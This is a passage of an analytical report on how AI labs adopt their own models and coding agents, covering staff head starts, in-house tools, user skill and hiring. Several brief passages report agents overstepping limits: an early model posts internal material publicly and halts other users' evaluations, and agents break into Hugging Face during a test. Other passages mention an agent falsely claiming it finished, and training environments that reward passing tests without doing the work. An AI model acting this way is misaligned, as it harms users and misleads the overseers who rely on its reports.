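The first row is the weakest because it counts every use of Claude, including the chatbot, which staff had before Claude Code. The survey's bands also leave enough uncertainty that the true average could be just under half. For merged code, a straight line between the two published figures would cross 50% in late 2025, about nine months after the preview. The real path was probably not straight, so that date is only a guess at the middle of a wide range.

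The time AI labs take to adopt their own models ranges from about six months to more than 18, depending on how adoption is measured. People were using an AI model in most of their work fairly soon. It took longer for AI to write most of the code, and longer still for agents to run for more hours than people worked. An adoption time for a lab's coding agent therefore means little without the measure used.

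Not all of this time was lag, because the tools kept improving. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. In late 2025 Claude failed at about three quarters of such tasks, so engineers who kept them for themselves then weren't slow to adopt it.

The figures also lack a good comparison group. Most surveys of ordinary firms measure whether the firm uses AI at all, which both labs did long before 2025. A fair test would compare the share of code that AI writes at a lab and at, say, a bank, measured the same way and counted from the day each got the same tool. It would also need more labs, since two young companies may be a poor guide to Google or Meta.

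The labs may not have been far ahead of every other software team. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, read OpenAI's report and remarked that this way of working took off there in 2026, as it did for "pretty much everyone else". If he is right, the jump in use at OpenAI may have come more from better agents, which developers elsewhere were also getting, than from anything special about working in a lab.

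## How much earlier do lab staff get a new model?

Developers outside the labs were getting better agents in 2026 too, but lab staff usually had the underlying models some weeks earlier. In the best-documented case, Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. Other known or estimated gaps run from about four weeks to ten months. In some cases, the lab doesn't plan to release the model.

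### From training to release

A lab first trains a model on a huge amount of text (pretraining), then trains it further to follow instructions, use tools and behave well (post-training). Along the way, it saves and tests copies of the unfinished model, known as snapshots.

Lab staff can start using a new model during the last part of its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a long document of test results published when the company announced Mythos Preview, describes how it had handled earlier models. Staff could start using a snapshot of those models as soon as tests run during training suggested it was ready. Staff may therefore work with several versions of a model before customers see one.

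Anthropic staff got the first early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model on April 7. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the head start as "at least six weeks". It was longer over most users, because in April Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, for defensive cybersecurity work. Everyone else had to wait until June 9, 15 weeks after staff first got Mythos Preview, for Claude Fable 5, a somewhat stronger model with extra safeguards.

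The head start probably lasted even longer for work that advances frontier AI development. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the public version passes a request to an older model if it detects an attempt at this work, such as building a system for pretraining. Anthropic says this shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI work. A company trying to build a rival to Claude might notice the restriction, but a bank wouldn't.

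### Documented head starts

For other models, the evidence for these dates is less direct. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* gives two older examples from OpenAI, GPT-4 and o1 (an early model trained to reason at length before answering). For GPT-5, the best clue to when staff had it is that METR received the model for testing on July 10, 2025, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. For GPT-6 Astra, the best clue is an Axios report from August 7, 2026, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, which said OpenAI was pausing internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

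| Model | Counted from | Counted to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Public release | About 7 months |
| o1 | Start of the period in which OpenAI kept it secret | End of that period | 10 months |
| GPT-5 | METR's access, July 10, 2025 | Public release, August 7, 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff access, February 24, 2026 | Announcement, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
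| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff access, February 24, 2026 | Release of Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Report of paused activities, August 7, 2026 | Start of release, September 3, 2026 | Just under 4 weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | In use by about mid-July 2026 | No planned release | No end |

Only the Mythos Preview rows start on a day when staff are known to have received a model. The GPT-4 figure probably overstates the head start, since a model fresh from pretraining is hard to use for ordinary work. The GPT-5 figure is more likely to be too low, because OpenAI's staff presumably had the model no later than METR did. The Astra figure could be too low, because OpenAI had the model before August 7, or too high, because the "internal activities" may have been mostly training and testing. All of these models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google may work differently.

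Redwood Research argues that labs now release models fairly soon after training and evaluating them, largely because of competition, so their staff don't learn about new capabilities much sooner than outsiders do. The argument holds for GPT-5 and perhaps Astra, but not for Mythos Preview or Model 2.

### Half of each cycle

Because new models arrive often, a six-week head start can put lab staff ahead of the public for much of the year. If a lab produces a model every 13 weeks and its staff get each one six weeks before the public, they have a model nobody else has for 6 of every 13 weeks, or 46% of the time.

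Three months is a realistic interval between releases. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and an updated version at the start of September.

The share is the head start divided by the length of the cycle, so it grows if labs take longer to release each model or if new models arrive more often.

| Head start | New model every 26 weeks | Every 13 weeks | Every 8 weeks |
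|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 15% | 31% | 50% |
| 6 weeks | 23% | 46% | 75% |
| 12 weeks | 46% | 92% | 100% |

With a 12-week head start and an 8-week cycle, staff get the next model before the public has the current one. They are always at least one model ahead, and two ahead half the time. If AI speeds up research at the labs while safety testing takes as long as before, the cycle could shorten while the head start stays the same, which would move staff to the right along a row of this table.

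Anthropic's figure for 2026 was well above 46%. The other models it released while its staff had Mythos Preview were weaker. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May 28, states that this model did not advance beyond the most capable one Anthropic already had. The public caught up on June 9 with the release of Fable 5. Axios reported on August 14 that a later model, Model 2, was in heavy use inside the company. The risk report behind that story covers events up to July 15, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, so staff probably had Model 2 by then. If so, they had a stronger model than Anthropic's ordinary customers for all but about 5 of the 24 weeks from late February to mid-August, or roughly four fifths of the time.

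This doesn't show how much stronger the model was. Thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index of overall capability, or about a month of progress. The gap was larger on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 50.3%. Thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2's capability because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't give it many general skills.

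The calculation also ignores rival labs. If OpenAI sells a model as good as the one Anthropic is holding back, a bank can buy OpenAI's. The relevant gap for the bank is between the model lab staff have and the best model on sale from any lab. This is no larger than the gap between the staff's model and their own lab's products.

### Why labs hold models back

Some of the delay comes from ordinary safety testing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. If a lab took this long and let its staff use the model in the meantime, they would get a four-week head start even if the tests found nothing wrong.

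Problems can lengthen this head start by delaying a model's release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved, but a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that its release slipped by some weeks because OpenAI paused everything after the incident and then spent extra time on safety.

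Not all of that delay lengthened the head start. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and Anthropic paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). A pause gives staff longer alone with a model only if they already have a usable snapshot when it begins. Otherwise, they wait along with everyone else.

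A lab can keep a model internal for much longer to protect its secrecy, as OpenAI did with o1. Once a model is public, competitors can see what is possible and start copying it. Charnock and colleagues note that even limited disclosures about internal models could reveal a new pretraining run to competitors well before release.

A shortage of computing power could have the same effect. Running a model for a few thousand employees takes far fewer chips than running it for millions of customers, so a lab could start using a model before it had enough chips to sell it. But a lab that short of chips might also ration the model among its own staff.

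Governments have become involved too. In June 2026, investors and executives wanted clear rules instead of ad hoc decisions about who gets access to new models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

The longest delays come when a lab decides that a model is too dangerous to release, or never meant to release it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic seems never to have meant to release Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models like this one without intending to release them.

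Labs may keep more models internal in future. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to these sources, many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use. Others thought the companies should stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to know how common each view is, but OpenAI confirmed that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

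If labs did stop releasing their best models, the head start would never end. Mills describes one proposal that would soften this by giving outsiders access through products for business, science or mathematics. An ordinary firm could then benefit from a frontier model, but couldn't use it however it liked.

Anthropic responded to Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. That is a reason to delay staff access too, which would shorten the head start. So far, the one such delay with a known length lasted just 24 hours, while Anthropic tested Mythos Preview before wide internal use. It was the first such wait at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says the company now also requires a model to pass similar tests before internal use.

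### Early access and faster adoption

If a lab's staff get each new model six weeks before a bank's staff and both learn at the same pace, the lab stays six weeks ahead, but its lead doesn't grow. If learning what to delegate takes ten weeks, the lab's staff won't use the model routinely until four weeks after its release.

If learning takes only two weeks, lab staff get four weeks of exclusive routine use in each 13-week cycle, or 31% of their time. The 46% figure is therefore an upper limit, and the actual advantage depends on how quickly staff learn.

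When a new model appears inside a tool that staff already use, they probably take closer to two weeks than ten to adopt it. By April 2026, no more than about nine weeks after the first staff got access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic was describing heavy use of it for coding, generating data and other work by agents. People can use a model heavily before they use it well, but staff don't seem to have needed months to get started.

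Early versions also have faults that customers never see. While preparing code for an employee, one early version of Mythos Preview posted internal technical material on a public website. When a researcher asked another to stop a single evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and changed the model's training several times in response.

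So staff were learning to use a model that kept changing, and they spent part of their head start finding problems for Anthropic to fix. The partners who got the model in April benefited from that work. Still, Anthropic called Mythos Preview very valuable in its early internal use, so these problems reduced the benefit of early access but did not eliminate it.

Access can also be partial. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model, trained to work on long tasks, that only some staff could use. OpenAI paused their access after the model failed in ways its tests had missed, and later restored it on a limited basis. Measuring a company's head start from the first user therefore overstates the head start most staff get. If a model is released six weeks after the first staff get it, but half the staff wait three weeks for access, the average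 head start is 4.5 weeks.

### What labs have to report

Outsiders can calculate the head start for Mythos Preview because Anthropic published the date staff got it. Laws on internal use don't guarantee that outsiders will be able to do this for other models.

Maheshwari and colleagues explain that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all require frontier developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and any remaining risk. Every quarter, developers covered by SB 53 must submit a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The EU code calls for a description of how a model has been used, including its role in developing other models.

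A regulator could learn from these reports that staff have been using an unreleased model. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers must disclose or make public about internal deployments. A lab could follow both without telling the public when its staff first used a model.

Quarterly reports are also infrequent enough that, if their timing is unrelated to that of six-week head starts, slightly more than half of these head starts would begin and end between one report and the next. A report can also miss a model that staff start using in the same month. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview that month.

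## What do labs gain by building coding tools for their own engineers?

Lab staff can also use new coding tools before the public can. Anthropic's engineers had Claude Code about three months before its public release, although its creator built the first version on a model that anyone could already pay to use. An in-house tool lets a lab connect models to its own code and documents, fix faults quickly and collect tasks for training the next model. But the tool can be worse than a rival's, and in 2026 some engineers at Google DeepMind reportedly threatened to quit if they lost access to Claude.

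### How Claude Code began

In September 2024, Boris Cherny joined a small team at Anthropic that built experimental products. To learn how the company's API worked, he wrote a program that ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The program was quick to make because it needed no graphical interface. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Cherny describes asking an early version what music he was listening to. To find out, Claude wrote code in a programming language Cherny didn't know and used it to open his music player.

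Most coding products could then do little more than finish the line a programmer was typing. The programmer still had to run the program, read the error message and work out what to change. A model that can run commands can do these steps itself. It reads the files, makes a change, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview from spring 2025, Cherny recalled that the prototype suddenly felt very useful once he let it use the terminal and write code. He later called this a "product overhang", because the model could already do the work but nobody had built a product that let it. The adoption lag for this kind of work had therefore already begun everywhere, including at Anthropic, where a new tool helped to end it.

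The people who sat near Cherny started using the prototype first. Gergely (2025) reports in *How Claude Code is built* that the team released a version for staff in November 2024. About 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. Staff debated whether to release Claude Code or keep it for themselves. The company released it in February 2025 as a single item in the announcement of a new model. By September 2025, more than 80% of its engineers who wrote code were using Claude Code day to day.

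This head start was probably worth three months at most, because Aider, an independent coding tool that also ran in the terminal, was already available, and a keen engineer elsewhere could work in a similar way. But Anthropic's staff also got later features before the public. In January 2026 they began using "auto mode", in which a second model checks each action so that the user doesn't have to approve it. The public got it on March 24, 7 to 12 weeks later, a gap at least as long as the six weeks for which staff had Mythos Preview before its announcement.

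### Claude Tag

Claude Tag puts Claude into the workplace chat program Slack. When someone mentions Claude in a message and describes a job, Claude does it and replies in the same thread, where colleagues can see the result and redirect Claude. Staff can also give Claude standing instructions, such as watching a channel for bug reports, proposing a fix for each one and notifying the engineer who last changed the affected code.

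*Introducing Claude Tag* (Anthropic, June 23, 2026) reports that the company's internal version of the tool was creating 65% of its product team's code. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), product manager Cat Wu gave the same number as a share of the product engineering team's pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and it may alter one line or a thousand. Wu said engineers still preferred Claude Code for their most complex tasks. If Claude Tag mostly handled small fixes, it could account for 65% of the pull requests but much less of the code. The figure also excludes Anthropic's researchers, so it is weak evidence of how they work.

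Claude Tag could still shorten the adoption lag in a way that Claude Code doesn't, because nobody has to remember to start an agent when a bug report arrives. Most of this work also happens in channels that colleagues can read, so people learn what to delegate by watching each other. Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison that this improved how everyone used Claude.

### What an in-house tool can reach

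Anthropic's internal version of Claude Tag can search any Slack channel open to all staff, look up product statistics and copy the codebase to check how a feature works. Customers can connect Claude Tag to the same kinds of material at their own companies, so the difference is mostly in what the tool is permitted to access. Anthropic has no outside supplier to vet, and its staff keep most of their channels open.

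OpenAI's Codex also began as an internal experiment, in late 2024, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Codex is built*. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, describes two early prototypes in Cerebral Valley's *OpenAI’s Codex Lets One Engineer Ship Like a Team of Ten*. One ran in the terminal, used simple rules to gather relevant code, and gave that code to a model to solve the problem in a single attempt. It soon had about 50 users. The other was an agent that looked for the information itself and worked in an isolated computing environment, and it grew to hundreds of users. OpenAI combined the two, and by around the end of 2025, about 95% of its software engineers used Codex.

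Codex became more useful as it gained access to more of OpenAI's internal documents and tools. In OpenAI's *Codex is for Everyone* (2026), Sottiaux says it did better at coding tasks when it could also read documents in Notion, where OpenAI keeps many of its notes. It can also send Slack messages. Before one launch, a product manager had Codex agents ask colleagues how their parts were going and update a shared plan while he talked with Sottiaux.

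OpenAI has another agent that it doesn't sell, which answers employees' questions about company data. According to Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, that data sat in 70,000 datasets, many of them easy to confuse. One table might include people who used ChatGPT without logging in, while a nearly identical one left them out. An employee can now ask a question in plain English, and the agent finds the right tables, writes the query and checks whether the result makes sense. It draws on past queries, experts' notes, the code that produces each table, and messages and documents that explain the company's terms.

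The agent also remembers corrections. In one example, a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator took it more than 22 minutes without memory and 1 minute 22 seconds with memory. Employees can only query data they already have permission to see.

An ordinary firm could build something similar. Xu and colleagues say they used the same OpenAI tools that outside developers can get, and VentureBeat reports that two engineers built the agent. Most of the gain comes from fitting a tool to one company's data, and a bank's own programmers could do that for their bank better than OpenAI could.

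Google has gone further by training models on its own code. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) describes "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant trained on the company's private data and available only to its staff. Models learn to program largely from public code, so they are best at popular languages and libraries. Claude Code's builders chose its programming language partly because Claude was already good at it. An outside model hasn't been trained on a large company's private libraries, so it has to look them up during each task. A model trained on those libraries can use them without that step.

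This is the clearest example of an advantage that an outside product can't match unless the company hands over its code for training. But Capital Brief, citing The Information, reports that Google can't release models trained on its internal code, although it can use them to improve the models it does release.

Meta seems to be building its own tools more to save money. *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* (Mann) describes the company as trying to phase out its use of expensive coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. With in-house tools, Meta could also avoid sending its code to a competitor and could train later models on the coding sessions.

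### From a fault to a training task

Suppose an Anthropic engineer asks Claude Code to fix a program that prepares training data. The agent changes the wrong file, doesn't run the tests, and reports that it has finished. The engineer posts a complaint in an internal channel that the tool's builders read.

A fix may start before any of the builders read the message. Cherny told Latent Space that a colleague had connected a very early version of Claude Code to one feedback channel, where it proposed fixes for the problems people posted. It solved enough of them to persuade Cherny to work this way. When a fix doesn't start automatically, a builder might change the agent's instructions or add a check that the tests have run.

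Engineers at a lab that builds its own coding tool can use a new version the day it is made. Gergely reports that in 2025 a team of about a dozen people was making 60 to 100 internal releases of Claude Code a day, and roughly one public release. ZenML recounts that Cherny noticed one Sunday night that both customers and colleagues were asking Claude to plan without writing code. He built a feature for this in 30 minutes and released it the next morning.

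Customers got that feature almost as soon as staff did, so quick repairs alone don't put a lab far ahead. Whose problems get fixed matters more. Toner and colleagues argue that model builders know AI research better than any other work, so they are likely to develop and test their models with it in mind. When an agent mishandles training code, the lab's engineers see the problem themselves and can change the agent, but if it mishandles an insurer's claims software, they may hear about it weeks later through customer support, or never. Over many rounds of repairs, this should make the tools fit the lab's work better than anyone else's.

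Wu told Willison that after an incident, her team adds the pull requests that caused it to the tests for Anthropic's automated code reviewer, so a later version of the reviewer that misses the same problem will fail. When a new model arrives, the team can run all the tests and switch to it if it does better than the old one. Wu called this the main reason for building the collection of tests. Testing this way should shorten the lag in adopting each new model, since engineers don't have to rediscover by trial and error what they can trust it with.

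The last step is to turn the failed task into training material. Labs train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires an environment with a task, the files to work on and an automatic way to score the result. For the faulty repair, the environment could include a copy of the code as it was that day, the engineer's original request, and tests that only a correct repair would pass. The next model could practise on it thousands of times.

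Labs need a lot of these environments, and their internal tools can help make them. An employee of a frontier lab told the CSET workshop that he was using such tools to generate about a thousand, far more than he could have made himself. It isn't clear from his account whether any of them came from colleagues' failed tasks, or how good they were. A badly made environment can do harm by rewarding a model for passing the tests without doing the work. It is well documented that labs turn faults into fixes and tests. It is plausible that they also use them in training, but that is harder to see from outside.

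The labs organise themselves as if it matters to develop coding tools and models together. Sottiaux told Cerebral Valley that OpenAI's Codex team puts researchers and product engineers in a single group of about 30, and that developing the model and its tools together gives better results. Cherny said that Anthropic wanted any early product to involve coding partly because this would help it build better coding models. A company that builds a coding tool on someone else's model can fix the tool, but it depends on the model's developer to fix the model.

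### Time and duplicated work

Building coding tools takes people who could be doing research, but only a few. Claude Code had two engineers in late 2024 and about ten by July 2025. By September 2025 it was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, so customers were paying for a tool that Anthropic's staff would have wanted anyway. A bank that wrote its own coding agent would probably have to pay the whole cost itself.

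Coding agents have also made new tools faster to build. Cherny told Fortune (2026) that his team made Cowork, a version of Claude Code for people who don't program, in about a week and a half, mostly with Claude Code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building an internal product without writing any code by hand. The team estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long, but this is only a rough estimate because nobody built a handwritten version for comparison.

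When tools are easy to build, several teams may build the same one. OpenAI merged its two Codex prototypes while they were still small. The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that Google, by contrast, had half a dozen coding products with different names, which current and former staff blamed on competing internal efforts. Google has since moved towards a common system called Antigravity, which Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* describes as linking search, the Gemini app and other products.

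In January 2026 Jaana Dogan, a Google engineer, wrote that people there had been trying since the previous year to build software for coordinating many agents, and that not everyone agreed on how. She gave Claude Code a three-paragraph description of the problem, and in an hour it generated what they had built. In the post, quoted in Willison (2026), Dogan added that it was a toy version based on existing ideas, so the hour did not include most of the thinking. Still, the result suggested that Google's engineers were missing out on a very good tool.

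### Limits on rival tools

Google barred most of its employees from using Claude Code or Codex, citing security, according to a Bloomberg story quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up On AI Coding*. Staff could apply for an exception if they had a business reason, and some DeepMind teams, including people working on Gemini, had more freedom. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind engineers are allowed to use Claude for coding* (2026) reports that when other staff objected to the unequal treatment, one suggestion was to take Claude away from everyone. Several DeepMind engineers then reportedly threatened to leave. The account is second-hand, but it fits other reports that DeepMind's researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Google's.

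Meta has a different worry about distillation, or training one model on the output of another. Mann reports that the company's internal guidelines strictly limit how engineers in its applied AI division use Claude Code and Codex while they build replacements. AI developers commonly forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, so an engineer who relied on Claude to help build its replacement could put Meta in breach of contract. A bank that uses Claude to write banking software doesn't have this problem.

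Amazon sells a coding tool called Kiro. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* (February 2026) described engineers there complaining that limits on Claude Code slowed them down. By contrast, Fortune reported that Microsoft's main engineering teams had widely adopted Claude Code by January 2026, even though Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot.

Labs have a reasonable case for limiting their engineers' use of rival coding tools. If Google's best engineers spend their days in Claude Code, their complaints and failed tasks can't do much to improve Gemini. Making them use the in-house tool leaves them somewhat less productive now but gives its builders better feedback. Whether this is worth it depends on how far behind the tool is and how quickly the builders respond. An engineer who finds a tool hopeless may stop using it, and then the builders learn very little.

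Google's experience in 2026 suggests that neglecting AI coding can seriously set a lab back. Some of its engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all, according to Bloomberg's sources. Android Authority reported in April that Google had begun tracking who used its internal tool, Jetski, and had made training sessions compulsory, although a spokesperson said that adoption was "tremendous". By August, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that this was because the company had failed to make AI coding a priority. Their accounts aren't enough to establish why the model was late, but if they were right, weak coding ability was slowing the development of the models that could have improved it.

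Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to give their staff in-house coding tools that were not much worse than the alternatives, but Cherny said in 2025 that people at Anthropic also used other companies' coding tools. Many of those tools could run Claude, so allowing them was a smaller concession than it would be for Google to let Gemini's developers use Claude.

### Faults that only customers meet

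In March 2026 customers began complaining that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic didn't at first reproduce the problems in its own use of the product. On April 23 the company published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three separate changes.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | March 4 | April 7 | 34 |
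| Deletion of old reasoning, with a bug that repeated it every turn | March 26 | April 10 | 15 |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 | April 20 | 4 |

The reasoning bug is the best evidence that staff can miss what customers see. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the software deleted it at every later turn too, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. An unrelated internal-only experiment made it harder to reproduce. So did a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most terminal sessions even when engineers tested the public version.

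The other two changes had less to do with internal builds. Anthropic knew that reducing Claude's reasoning made it slightly less intelligent, but misjudged how much customers would mind. It tested the instruction about shorter messages for several weeks without noticing a problem, then found a 3% drop in performance when it ran a broader set of tests. InfoQ (2026) lists staff using different builds among the reasons Anthropic missed all three faults, but the postmortem links those differences specifically to the reasoning bug.

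Early access to models may have made the faults harder for Anthropic's staff to detect. All three affected versions of Sonnet and Opus that customers were using. By then some staff had Mythos Preview, and anyone who had switched to it was less likely to notice that Opus had become forgetful. This is a guess, since the postmortem doesn't mention it, but any lab whose staff use a newer model than its customers would have the same difficulty.

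OpenAI has had similar trouble. After customers reported that Codex had got worse, Sottiaux's team investigated about 30 possible causes. He said a customer may see a fault that an engineer doesn't because their requests go through different hardware, or because the model doesn't give the same answer every time.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code. This should catch more bugs, but those employees will get new features only when the public does, so the company gives up part of its head start.

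## How much do skilled staff, cheap computing and the lack of a purchase process help?

Even if a bank got a new model and a good coding agent on the same day as a lab's own staff, the lab would still have three advantages. Its people know the model better, they can use it without paying the API price, and they don't have to go through a purchase process. A typical OpenAI researcher uses tens of times as many dollars' worth of tokens as a typical developer elsewhere. The skill advantage looks smaller than this gap in usage, at least in the part that anyone has measured. Skipping the purchase process helps most when an ordinary firm would be making its first purchase.

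### Knowing the model and knowing the subject

Toner and colleagues argue that lab researchers are well placed to use AI partly because they build it. They know what a model does well and what it does badly, so they can choose tasks that suit it. One researcher at the CSET workshop said that on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

The best data on users' skill come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

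The rating reflects expertise in the particular task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used that language counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce.

Claude also judged whether each session achieved what the user wanted. The strictest measure, "verified success", also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, committed code or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, and users at intermediate level or above in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices failed and ended up with no code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures compare sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, and separate users in software jobs from the rest.

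Most of the benefit therefore comes from being competent at the subject, and most people at a bank are competent at banking. If everyone at a lab worked at the expert level and everyone at the bank at the intermediate level, the lab's rate of verified success would be about five percentage points higher. That means a little under 20% more successful sessions, which is useful but can't explain a large difference in adoption.

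Coding skill mattered even less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. They may be good at delegating, or they may be more likely to tell Claude that it succeeded, which counts as evidence of success. But the average lawyer would probably do worse than these figures suggest, because lawyers who install a coding agent are not typical.

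Experts also got more work out of each instruction. Claude took 12 actions and produced 3,200 words of output in response to a typical expert prompt, compared with about 5 actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. Much of this gap exists because experts use Claude for different work. After Anthropic controlled for that and a few other differences, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output.

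Some of the effect of expertise on success may come from how the study measures success. A user who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert and is also more likely to leave a passing test in the transcript, which helps the session count as a verified success. The looser measure, at least partial success, depends less on such evidence, but it still rises from 77% for novices to 91–92% for users at the intermediate level and above.

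The bigger problem is that the study measures how well people know their subject, while the argument from the CSET workshop is about how well they know the model. There is some evidence that knowing the model matters. Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, looked at the longest 1% of its customers' Claude Code sessions. Sessions that people mostly left alone produced about eleven times as much net code as those they supervised heavily. Jellyfish thinks the successful users had set their agents up better. But people also step in when an agent is failing, so the failures may have caused some of the supervision.

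Outsiders can learn how a model behaves by using it, and by June 2026 Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Lab staff probably have their largest skill advantage in the first weeks of a new model, when nobody outside the lab has used it. If so, much of that advantage is another benefit of early access.

### Fewer junior staff

Anthropic's technical staff have also become more senior. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, according to the workforce report by Wilmers and colleagues. These figures don't establish that Anthropic adopts AI quickly because its staff are experienced.

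The order of events suggests that adopting Claude mostly led to a more senior staff, rather than the reverse. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the report, says talk of needing fewer juniors began in January 2026 in the teams that used Claude most, which had found they could increasingly leave writing code and finding bugs to it. One employee said the kind of performance engineer they wanted had changed practically overnight. By April, engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. In a survey that month, roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams said AI had led them to cut back on hiring, as did one in five in software engineering. A more senior staff may then speed up further adoption, especially as managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement when they hire, but the report doesn't measure that effect.

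Anthropic may have more juniors than before, even though the shares fell. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the report at length, notes that the company tripled in size in a year and kept hiring more technical staff. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the total because departments such as sales grew faster. If these changes happened over the same period, the number of junior technical staff rose to about 1.8 times its earlier level (3 × 56/61 × 14/21).

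Anthropic's growing fame probably wasn't the main reason the junior share fell. Fame should have attracted more experienced applicants to non-technical departments too, but Park reports that the junior share barely changed there.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which several outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing. The hiring change isn't limited to labs. In Anthropic's interviews for *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 businesses that use Claude also described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

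A lab may have a staffing advantage that is harder to copy, because it has plenty of work for people who have become good at directing its model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes an Anthropic team that used to write short pieces of text for the company's website. In spring 2026 the team started using AI to write them, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. An insurer whose copywriters automated their own jobs might have no similar work for them.

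### What the staff's tokens would cost

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of tokens a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. At those rates, a year of 230 working days would come to about $138,000 at the median and $1.6 million at the 90th percentile. The median researcher had not yet used $138,000 of tokens in a full year, because use was far lower in January.

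Anthropic's researchers may use as much or more. By Park's account, the agents they ran interactively in August worked 19 hours for every hour of human work, assuming each person worked a 40-hour week.

Ordinary firms spend far less. The table shows OpenAI's figures as monthly averages beside Jellyfish's data from its customers. It also includes a start-up with seven developers, one of 15 businesses whose staff spoke to Gergely for *The Pulse* in spring 2026.

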